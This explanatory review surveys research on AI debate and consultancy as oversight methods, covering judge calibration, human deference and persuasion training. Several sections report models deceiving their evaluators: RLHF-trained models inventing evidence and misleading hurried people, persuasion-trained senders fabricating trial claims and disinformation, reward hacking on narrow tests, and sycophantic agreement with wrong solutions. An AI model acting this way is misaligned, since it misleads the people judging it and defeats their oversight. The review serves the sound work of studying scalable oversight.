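In open debate, the antagonist must still take whatever answer is left. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed this last assignment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it. A critic decides whether it agrees, then argues for its own opinion. Both can be right, and neither may switch sides later. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, where the proposer also chooses its side, so only the critic is new.

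The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 visual puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers measured the judge by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}},$$

where TP counts the times the judge gave that verdict rightly, FP the times it gave it wrongly, and FN the times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A judge that accepts everything from a proposer who is right 74% of the time has an accuracy of 74%, but F1 scores of 0.85 and 0, and a macro-F1 of only 0.43. This makes the measure suitable for comparing methods in which judges tend to agree with the agent.

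| Debater and judge | Task | Solves alone: debater, judge | Gain from debate in macro-F1 | Judge checks claims: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
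| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The last two differences are not significant. The first depends partly on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt improved the consultancy judge and cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The researchers consider 7.3 the safer estimate, and the range of 7 to 16 points for the three successful pairings uses it.

Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct ones that it rejected hardly changed. The opposite happened with critics rewarded only for rejections. A critic that may agree and gets no reward for objecting has no incentive to invent flaws. When critics of this kind made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions.

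### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must treat what the critic writes as something to check.

For the first condition, they compare the critic's agree-or-disagree decisions with the verdicts of a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. The critic was clearly better than the judge in the successful pairings, slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing, and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing. The advantage that matters is the critic's over this particular judge. Its advantage over itself as a solver doesn't explain the results, because every debater, including the two that didn't help, was better at checking solutions than at finding them.

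For the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge worked anything out for itself before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the reviewed consultancies but only 31% of the debates (last column of the table). Once a critic had spoken, the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Kenton and colleagues had seen something similar in an earlier sample of failed debates on logic puzzles, where the debater with the true answer often identified the flaw in the other's reasoning but the judge failed to use it.

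Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. Testing them separately would require pairing a lazy judge with an excellent critic, or a careful judge with a mediocre one. The checking also may not have contributed much. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after debate was within three points of the critic's own, so a judge that copied the critic's opinion would have done about as well. Copying works as long as the critic is sincere. Checking would matter more with a critic that had learned to fool the judge, but these critics had no such training.

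The critic's opening accounted for the whole gain. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94 to 99% of problems. In preliminary tests on the programming problems, a second consultant couldn't replace the critic. Elasky and colleagues suggest one solution, one independent critique and one verdict as a cheap method for labelling solutions. They don't extend this suggestion to training, where later speeches might teach the debaters something even if they never change a verdict.

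The researchers call their conditions a hypothesis and warn that five pairings can't establish a general law. Even a measure unrelated to debate would rank the two unsuccessful pairings last one time in ten. The researchers also looked at the judge's ability and the gap between solving and checking, but neither fitted the results, and trying several measures makes it more likely that one fits by luck. Both puzzle pairings succeeded and two of the three code pairings failed, so the type of task could be part of the explanation. As the researchers note, the puzzles are much harder, and the pairings don't separate the critic's advantage from more general differences in capability.

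### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a consultant to choose between two fixed answers and then recorded which answers it came to prefer. The closest is the 2026 baseline of Kenton and colleagues, in which the proposer faced the judge without a critic. This is effectively open consultancy, including the chance to reason before committing to an answer.

The result gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Accuracy rose at first, so for a while the easiest way to convince the judge was to give the right answer. It later fell, as one would expect once the proposer had learned to make wrong answers convincing.

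The decline could mean that the proposer chose answers it knew to be wrong, or that it put less effort into solving the problems once its solutions passed without it, and then defended honest mistakes with false confidence. One could distinguish these explanations by asking the trained model the same questions with no judge to convince and comparing its replies with the answers it defends. The comparison would be cleaner on questions with two fixed options that the model could already answer before training, because a switch to the wrong option would be unlikely to come from failing to find the right one.

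Roger proposed a stricter test, which adds a small bonus $\epsilon$ to the consultant's reward whenever it defends a wrong answer. The consultant should then remain honest only where

$$c_T - c_F > \epsilon.$$

Without a bonus for defending wrong answers, a consultant may defend true ones only because it started out that way and training never gave it a reason to change. If it still defends them as the bonus grows, the judge must be rewarding honesty. The instructions to answer wrongly in the 2026 experiments were a rough version of this test, but training can teach a consultant to ignore an instruction, whereas a bonus in the reward applies throughout training.

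## How the assignment rule affects calibration

When an agent chooses its own answer, the choice itself is evidence for the judge. If such agents are right 90% of the time, a judge can be 90% confident in the chosen answer without reading the argument. If a coin toss picked the answer, the judge should start at 50%. This starting point affects calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, three quarters of the answers that a calibrated judge rates at 75% are correct. A judge that is very good at weighing arguments can still be miscalibrated if it starts from the wrong base rate.

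### One argument under five rules

The numbers in this part apply Bayes' rule to the assignment rules and don't come from a published study. Let $b$ be the base rate and $L$ the likelihood ratio of an argument, meaning how many times as likely such an argument is for a correct answer as for a wrong one. The judge's confidence in the argued answer should then be

$$p = \frac{L\,b}{L\,b + (1-b)}.$$

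Suppose that $L = 3$. In terms of odds, the argument triples whatever odds the judge started with.

| How the agent got its answer | Base rate | Odds before reading | Odds after reading | Warranted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin between the correct answer and a wrong one | 50% | 1 : 1 | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| One of four options, drawn uniformly | 25% | 1 : 3 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Critic objects to a proposer who is right 75% of the time | 25% | 1 : 3 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
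| Agent chooses and is right 90% of the time | 90% | 9 : 1 | 27 : 1 | 96.4% |
| Correct answer only | 100% | certain | certain | 100% |

A judge that learned under the coin toss will report 75% in every row. When agents draw one of four options, only half of the answers it rates at 75% are correct, so the judge is overconfident. It is underconfident when agents choose for themselves, because more than 96% of the answers with that rating are then correct. The judge has read the argument correctly in both cases.

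If only the base rate changes, from $b_{\text{old}}$ to $b_{\text{new}}$, the repair is simple:

$$\text{logit}\,p_{\text{new}} = \text{logit}\,p_{\text{old}} + \text{logit}\,b_{\text{new}} - \text{logit}\,b_{\text{old}}.$$

Moving from the coin toss to free choice adds 2.20 to the judge's log-odds of 1.10, giving 3.30, or a probability of 96.4%.

In practice the likelihood ratio probably changes too. An agent that chooses a wrong answer has usually found something in its favour, so its arguments for that answer may be better than those of an agent that was assigned it. If $L$ falls from 3 to 1.5 for this reason, the warranted confidence is 93.1%. Calibration also requires knowing the new base rate. A uniform draw from four options fixes it at 25% if exactly one option is right, but the accuracy of an agent that chooses freely has to be measured against an answer key.

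A simple way to test whether a judge starts from the wrong prior is to average its confidence in the argued answer over many cases. If the judge is calibrated, that average should equal the base rate at which the argued answer is correct. When a fair coin decides which answer is argued, the average should be 50%, however good the arguments are. Passing this test isn't enough, since a judge that always says 50% also passes.

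### What an agent's certainty is worth

An agent with an assigned answer expresses as much certainty as the judge will reward. Suppose debaters say the text "clearly states" their answer in 90% of speeches for correct answers and 85% of speeches for wrong ones (these numbers are also invented). The phrase then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and should raise the judge's probability that the answer is correct from 50% to 51.4%. The same words would be much stronger evidence from a person with no stake in the verdict.

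When an agent chooses which answer to defend, its choice gives the judge information about what it believes, which is lost if a coin toss assigns the answer. Free choice doesn't make the agent's wording honest, though, because the reward still favours sounding certain.

Comparing the two sides recovers some of the missing information. Suppose the judge reads the advocate of A alone and gives A a confidence of 0.8, then reads the advocate of B alone and gives B 0.7. A judge who heard only one of them would accept that one's answer. But 0.7 for B amounts to 0.3 for A, and the average for A is

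$$\frac{0.8 + (1 - 0.7)}{2} = 0.55.$$

In ensembled consultancy, Arnesen and colleagues average the judge's scores for an answer across two consultancies, one arguing for each answer. They expected this to help with judges whose scores are systematically too high or too low. A constant bias toward whoever is speaking cancels in the average. Suppose an unbiased judge would give answer A 0.6 when A's consultant speaks and 0.5 when B's consultant speaks, for an average of 0.55. If the judge adds 0.2 to the speaker's answer, A's scores become 0.8 and 0.3, and the average is still 0.55.

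Averaging picks the right winner here, but it gives a different confidence from Bayes' rule. For a judge that starts at 50%, a confidence of 0.8 in A means a likelihood ratio of 4 for A, and 0.7 in B means one of 7/3 for B. If the two speeches are independent, the odds in favour of A are 4 divided by 7/3, which gives a confidence of 63%. The methods differ more when both speeches favour the same answer. If the judge gives A 0.9 after reading A's advocate and gives B 0.1 after reading B's, averaging gives 90% for A and Bayes' rule gives 98.8%. The 98.8% is probably too high, though, because two speeches about the same text, read by the same judge, are not independent.

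With $n$ options, exactly one of them correct, the same reasoning gives option $i$ a probability of

$$\frac{L_i}{L_1 + \dots + L_n}.$$

In the fire question, if the advocate of "carelessness" has $L = 3$ and the other three advocates have $L = 1$, "carelessness" gets 3/6, or 50%. If the advocate of "dry grass" also reaches 3, each of those two answers gets 37.5%. A judge that read either advocate alone would have said 50%. These percentages reflect only how good a case the agents could find for each answer, not what the agents believe.

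### A judge that agreed with lone advocates

Before its fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although a coin toss had picked the consultant's answer. This rate alone doesn't show whether the judge was calibrated. A calibrated judge could agree that often if it was only mildly confident when it agreed and almost certain the consultant was wrong when it disagreed. Because the coin toss makes the consultant right half the time, a calibrated judge's confidence in the consultant must average 50%, so its confidence when it agrees can average at most 0.50/0.72, or 69%.

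As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo wrote down probabilities that clustered at the ends of the scale. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on human verdicts so that it would start from the 50/50 base rate. They trained it to write its confidence as text, but the best-calibrated number was the probability it gave to each debater's name when it was about to name the winner. On validation transcripts, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated for both debate and consultancy. This comparison measures calibration in the strict sense, which is how closely the judge's confidence matches how often it is right.

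The correction did not transfer smoothly to new speakers. The fine-tuned judge had learned from transcripts in which the consultant was a person or GPT-4-Turbo. It accepted the first Llama 3 consultant only 36% of the time, and the researchers suspect this was because that consultant was less skilled or simply sounded different. The rate later rose to about 50%, which is what one would hope to see when a coin toss assigns the answers. But it rose because the consultant had learned to persuade this judge, so the rise is weak evidence about the judge's calibration.

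### When deferring is sensible

When a coin toss decides whether the agent argues for the right or the wrong answer, a judge who always agrees with the agent scores 50%, so deference looks bad by design. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that experimenters like this arrangement because it yields equal numbers of cases in which the agent is right and wrong, which makes both equally easy to study. But this method can't show what happens to people who know that a system is usually right, as most users do.

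The assignment rule affects the judge's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). Lower is better. A judge that gives 75% confidence to every answer the agent defends scores 0.19 if the agent chooses its answers and is right 75% of the time. If a coin toss picks the answers, the same judge scores 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. A judge that knows only the base rate $b$, the fraction of defended answers that are correct, scores $b(1-b)$. That is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an agent that is right 90% of the time, so Brier scores from experiments with different assignment rules aren't comparable.

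Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They gave a probability before and after talking to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. The model's own answer was right on three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read an argument for each option.

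| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants after talking to the model | 69% |
| Participants who also read an argument for each option | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

People who copied the model would have done at least as well as either group. The group that saw no prepared arguments did significantly worse than the model, while the difference between the model and the group that saw them could be due to chance.

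The participants' probabilities show how far they deferred to the model. A judge who knows only that the model is right 75% of the time should multiply the odds of its answer by 3. On average, participants without prepared arguments multiplied them by about 5, and those who had read both arguments by about 2.9. (These averages come from the researchers' reported log-odds.) Participants didn't know the 75% figure, and the conversation could have given them good reasons to move further. It gave them some, because they multiplied the odds of the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong, though this still moved them towards the wrong answers.

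Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Yet the group without the arguments had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.329 against 0.376. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the base rate. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the group without the arguments was more confident in the model, which was usually right. The researchers warn that the result may not hold elsewhere. If a coin toss had assigned the answers, that group would probably have had the worse score. (Both scores look too high for people who were right about 70% of the time, possibly because the researchers added up the errors for both options, which doubles the score.) The Brier score is this study's closest measure of calibration, but it also rewards judges for telling right answers from wrong ones.

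The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read an answer that GPT-4 had chosen and defended, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received a list of research questions from the same model. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. The research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. This suggests that they used the evidence poorly, since people who weigh new evidence correctly become less confident in wrong answers on average. Confirmation bias would be expected to produce this pattern, because it leads people to look for support for an answer they already lean towards.

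The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) also re-examined a well-known 2022 result in which people who talked to a model answered hard questions better than either could alone. On the general-knowledge questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, and those that ended in a wrong answer averaged 5.6. Participants may therefore have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy involves no real checking, and it helps less as models come to know everything their users know. But people probably also talk longer about questions they find hard, so the number of turns is weak evidence about strategy. Recchia and colleagues limit their negative results to the simple methods they tried, and they did not test debates of several rounds.

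### Changes of mind after one side or two

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, again uses assigned answers but also records each judge's initial belief. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten areas of science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Each judge chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and then chose and rated again. Claude Opus 4.5 did all the arguing, in three rounds. The researchers balanced the judges so that roughly half started with a false belief about the general topic.

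The human part of the study has 507 judgments across five conditions. The table covers the two conditions in which the same person judged a statement both before and after.

| | Judges | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 | 4.3% | 20.7% |

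Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but about equally toward the right and wrong answers. This is what we would expect if people follow a persuasive speaker whose side is chosen by coin toss, since the speaker is wrong half the time. In debates, people who changed their minds mostly moved to the right answer. When the researchers asked another group about a related statement, 50.6% were right before the debate and 58.4% after, but the difference could be due to chance.

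The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the contrast with consultancy is less certain than the table suggests. The debate judges happened to start ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and chance could easily produce their final lead of nine points in groups of this size. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

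Confidence rose much faster than accuracy in consultancy. The gap between the two grew from 6 points to 25, while in debate it shrank from 17 to 10. The researchers suspect overconfidence, but the gap is only a rough sign of miscalibration because the ratings are not probabilities. A rating of 0 meant "not at all confident", whereas a pure guess between two statements has a 50% chance of being right.

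They also analyzed whether confidence can separate good judgments from bad ones. Of the people who had read a debate on the statement they judged, 61.3% were right. This rose to 74.0% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more, and 75.0% among those who rated it at 85 or more. Confidence is therefore useful for deciding which verdicts to trust, and three-person votes weighted by confidence were slightly more accurate than plain majority votes (65.3% against 62.5%). However, the highest ratings overstated the probability of being right by at least ten points.

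Model judges behaved differently. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy and from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, but only the drop after consultancy was significant. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the small Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models already had most of the relevant facts, so a debate could add little information and could easily mislead them.

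The researchers also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief. After consultancy, judges with the true belief fell from 92% to 75%, and those with the false one rose from 11% to 21%. Partial deference explains both movements. If a judge adopts the consultant's side in a share $d$ of cases and otherwise keeps its own view, a coin toss pulls its accuracy towards 50%:

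$$\text{accuracy after} = (1-d) \times \text{accuracy before} + d \times 0.5.$$

The first group's figures fit $d = 0.40$ and the second group's fit $d = 0.26$. Had the consultant chosen its side and been right 90% of the time, the same amount of deference would have left the first group at 91% and raised the second to 31%. These estimates are not in the paper. The judge would behave identically in both experiments, but consultancy would appear to mislead judges in one and help them in the other. All of these figures measure accuracy and agreement, not whether the models' confidence was justified.

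### A judge calibrated before training

When an agent trains under a free choice of answers, its accuracy changes as it learns, and so does the base rate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measures how well a judge stays calibrated during such changes, though not in debate. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solves maths problems. A much larger judge without the answer key rates the probability that the final answer is correct, and that rating is the reward. Both authors work at FuturixAI, which built the judge, and the training results come from a single run per reward.

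The judge is asked whether the answer is correct and given two options, "correct" and "incorrect". A trained output layer gives a probability for each, so the judge doesn't write an evaluation. The researchers ask twice, with the options in both orders, and average the results to cancel out any preference for a position. Without the averaging, an ordinary language model judge, scored by its next-word probabilities, lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on one benchmark and 8.8 on another, while their own judge lost at most 0.8. These losses are in accuracy, but a judge that favours whichever option comes first will also give distorted probabilities.

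The next step is calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor pass the averaged probability $p$ through

$$r = \sigma\big(\alpha \cdot \text{logit}(p) + \beta\big)$$

and choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had given to maths problems. They found $\alpha = 1.04$ and $\beta = -0.56$. With $\alpha$ so close to 1, the formula does little more than add a constant to the log-odds, which is exactly the form of the base-rate correction above. The constant therefore suits the mixture of right and wrong answers in the calibration data, of which 36% were right.

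To measure calibration, the researchers sort the judge's ratings into ten bands and compare the average rating in each band with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. On 25,600 answers that the policy produced during training, it was 0.074 for their judge and 0.141 for the ordinary judge, which had the same underlying model and the same two corrections. They also report Brier scores, which were 0.077 and 0.106 respectively, because a judge that always states the base rate has no calibration error but cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

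The constant no longer fit when the base rate changed. On the full set of training problems, most of which the small model could solve at least half the time, the judge's average rating was 4 to 6 points too low. Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained only on problems the model mostly failed. The model was right 17% of the time on these problems, but the judge's average rating was 28%. Bayes' rule predicts both errors from the 36% base rate in the calibration data. If only the base rate had changed, answers rated 50% on the hard problems would have been right about 27% of the time.

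Besides the change in base rate, the judge became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones on the hard problems. Given a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, it rated the correct one higher 96% of the time on the full set and 89% of the time on the hard problems. Shifting the constant wouldn't fix this. The researchers propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers. They haven't tried this on the hard maths problems, but on programming tasks a hundred labels cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

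Better calibration did not lead to a clearly better model. On MATH500, a standard test of 500 maths problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the calibrated judge, 75.5% with the ordinary one and 76.9% with the answer key, and the difference between the two judges could be noise. The training method helps explain this, because it samples eight answers to each problem and rewards each one by how far its rating exceeds the average of the eight. A judge that rates all eight too high by the same amount therefore gives the same training signal as a calibrated one. A wrong base rate shifts the ratings equally in log-odds, which changes the gaps between them but not their order.

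## What carries over to other judges and to unassigned questions

An agent's behaviour, like a judge's calibration, can change outside its training conditions. The agent therefore needs separate tests with judges it did not train against, in arguments about new kinds of material, and on ordinary questions for which nobody has assigned it a side.

To test an agent with a new judge, researchers should keep the same questions and assigned answers, use a judge that played no part in training (ideally a person), and measure judge accuracy as well as the win rate. The win rate can rise just because the training judge and the new one share a weakness. To test the agent on a new task, they should still assign it an answer to argue for and check whether its good and bad habits persist. To test it in ordinary use, they should stop assigning answers and compare what it says with what it said before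 training and with what it seems to believe.

### Judges the agent did not train against

Evidence agents picked sentences that also swayed judges they had never trained against. On QuALITY, win rates with the training judge and with a new judge correlated at 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested the same kind of transfer after reinforcement learning.

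Cheng and You trained a sender model, Llama 3.2 3B, to win support for claims taken from collections of online debates and arguments. A receiver model rates its position on each claim from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"), and the sender's reward is the rise in that rating. They trained the sender on about 2,700 examples against a fixed Llama 3.1 8B, then tested it on two other receivers. The table gives the average rise in points for one of their two training algorithms. The other gave similar results.

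| Receiver | One round, before → after training | Three rounds, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | −0.01 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 → 1.45 | 1.34 → 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.86 |

Over three rounds, training helped more against Mistral than against the receiver the sender had trained with. Cheng and You conclude that the sender did not simply learn to exploit one model. But Mistral was easy to persuade from the start, and the gain with Qwen is small enough to be noise. On claims from Change My View, a Reddit forum, the sender's score with Qwen over three rounds fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65.

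All three receivers are small language models and may well share weaknesses. Cheng and You recruited 45 people only to check whether the Llama receiver's changes of position looked reasonable, and that check used a different model as the sender. The claims are also matters of opinion, and the sender always argues in favour of them. So the experiment shows some transfer of persuasiveness, but it can't show whether a new judge would reach correct verdicts more often.

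Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured how training a model to persuade affects people's attitudes. The 835 participants read texts on ten political questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. The researchers first trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. Further training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model.

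The last stage used preference optimisation on pairs of arguments, one of which had shifted earlier readers' views more than the other. It added only 0.03. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters with a related method but used fresh pairs from the debaters' own contests, so the null result may not apply to their debaters. Still, it suggests that learning which arguments worked on one group of readers doesn't automatically make a model more convincing to another group.

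### Tricks that also work on people

Models that learn to exploit one judge can also exploit others. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models using automatic stand-ins for human raters, then showed the models' outputs to real people.

In one experiment, researchers gave a version of Llama 2 7B a QuALITY story, a question, the correct answer and the best distractor. The model picked an answer and argued for it, as in Roger's open consultancy. This is closer to a direct test of his proposal than the 2026 baseline without a critic, because the model chose between two fixed options and the researchers recorded how often it chose correctly. They tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments in Khan and colleagues' experiments and the other on general ratings of chatbots.

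In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The evaluators had three minutes for each QuALITY question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

| Training | Change in approval by people | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
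|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward from general ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. In the first row, people who could read the story ended up choosing the wrong answer more than half the time.

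A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where the extra approval went. Let $W$ be the share of all answers that are wrong and approved, $R$ the share that are right and approved, and $C$ the share that are right. The approval rate is $W + R$ and the rate of wrong verdicts is $W + C - R$. If $C$ stays the same, adding the changes in the two rates gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{wrong verdicts}}{2}.$$

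In the three rows of the table, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved rose by about 10.8, 8.4 and 14.4 percentage points. The share that were right and approved changed by −4.8, +1.0 and roughly 0 points. Almost all of the added persuasiveness therefore benefited wrong answers. This is evidence against the assumption that true answers are easier to defend, at least when evaluators are hurried and there is no opponent.

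When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so reinforcement learning by itself did not cause the misleading behavior. With the stand-in rewards, the model trained on QuALITY picked misleading passages, invented evidence that people found more convincing than before, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument.

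Nobody had told these models to mislead or assigned them a wrong answer. So a model can become misleading without practice at defending assigned falsehoods. The experiment doesn't show whether such practice would have made the problem worse, and people evaluated the models only on the kinds of task used in training.

Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 observation by MacDiarmid and colleagues that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Debate training could in principle carry this risk under any assignment rule, because debaters may learn to exploit the judge.

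### Invented evidence in new tasks

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, come closest to measuring honesty before and after training with an assigned side. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A sender model always argues for the prosecution, using a fixed list of evidence, and a larger model plays the juror. After three rounds, the main part of the sender's reward is

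$$\mu_3 - \mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's probabilities of conviction at the start and the end.

With a juror who started at 10%, training raised the average gain of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.49 to 0.86. It also raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. For example, Francis Smith was tried in 1804 for murdering Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The evidence did not include the sender's claim that no one had reported seeing a phantom on the night in question.

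The trained models also invented more claims than before training on two tasks they had not been trained on. In one, the model played a seller who wanted a buyer to view a house. In the other, it played a nutritionist who wanted a patient to change their diet. An 8-billion-parameter model invented more than twice as many claims as before. The nutrition task had only 28 test cases, but the house task had 211.

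This is good evidence of transfer to new tasks, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the seller and the nutritionist still have someone to persuade. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar pattern in models trained to win over simulated audiences. In elections, where the models also had a side to promote, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, despite instructions to stay truthful.

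One part of the Old Bailey experiment did test the models without an assigned side. Wei and colleagues collected invented claims from different stages of training and asked the models, outside the trial, whether each claim was true of the case. Models from later stages wrongly accepted more of the same claims. They made even more mistakes when they were asked partway through their own argument to the juror. The researchers conclude that some of the inventions are honest errors, because the model can no longer tell that the evidence doesn't support them.

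All the claims in this test were false, however. A model that had merely become more inclined to answer "true" would have produced the same result, so a fairer test would mix in genuine evidence. The test also measures whether a model recognises a falsehood, not whether it is willing to state one. When the researchers trained the sender to recognise invented claims, it did so almost perfectly but used about as many dishonest tactics as before.

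### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

If arguing for false answers during training can make a model less honest elsewhere, the training instructions may affect how far this effect spreads. Two teams tested this in 2025 with a technique both called inoculation prompting. They took training examples that show an unwanted behaviour, added an instruction to produce that behaviour, and then used the trained model without the instruction.

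In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on programs that cheat by working only for the one test case shown in the problem. When the training prompts included an instruction to write such programs, the model cheated less on new problems and solved more of them than a model trained on the same programs without the instruction. Instructions on unrelated matters, such as avoiding the programming language C#, worked much worse.

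Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and capital letters. When the training examples included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but often kept the capitals. The team also used the method against emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code normally makes a model give some malicious answers to unrelated questions. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated these answers, although it still learned to write insecure code.

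Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model less in general. As an invented example, suppose a model shows a behaviour 5% of the time, training raises this to 95% in the training context, and a third of the change in log-odds spreads to ordinary prompts. Without an instruction, the log-odds rise by 5.9 in the training context and 2.0 elsewhere, so the behaviour appears in 27% of ordinary answers. If an instruction raises the rate in the training context to 75% before training starts, training adds only 1.8 to the log-odds there and about 0.6 elsewhere, so the behaviour appears in 9% of ordinary answers. An instruction that leaves the starting rate at 5% would not reduce the spread.

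The experiments broadly fit this explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training tended to protect better. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with insecure code, a harmless instruction that resembled an effective one but did not mention the flaws in the code had no effect.

### Whether an assigned side works like such a request

When a debater's prompt assigns it the answer "dry grass", the prompt itself asks for a defence of that answer, so training need not teach the model to defend such answers unprompted. Assigning sides could therefore reduce how much false advocacy spreads to ordinary questions. This is an inference, because neither team tested debate or any other assigned advocacy.

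Another experiment by Tan and colleagues somewhat supports the inference. After they taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction. Telling a model to act as a debater or a lawyer might work similarly, since language models are trained on a great deal of text about both. But the effect was unreliable, because "You are Alice", naming a second character who wrote in capitals, protected much less well against capitals.

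The main weakness of the inference is that assigning a side specifies which answer to defend, but not how to defend it. The assignment makes the model almost certain to defend "dry grass" from the start, but hardly more likely to invent a quotation. The model in the example above would therefore be protected against taking sides unprompted, but its habit of inventing evidence could spread as if there had been no instruction. The Old Bailey results are consistent with this, since the sender always had an assigned side and still made things up in other tasks.

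Wichers and colleagues found that small differences in an instruction's wording affect how well it works. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on conversations in which a user proposes a correct solution to a maths problem and the model praises the user and confirms it. The model then also confirmed wrong solutions, a form of sycophancy. Training with the instruction to *behave* as if the solution were correct reduced this during later use. Instructions to *say* that the user was correct, or to *respond* as if the solution were correct, worked poorly. Asking for praise reduced later praise but mostly left the false agreement in place. An assigned side tells a model what to say, so it seems closer to the instructions that worked poorly.

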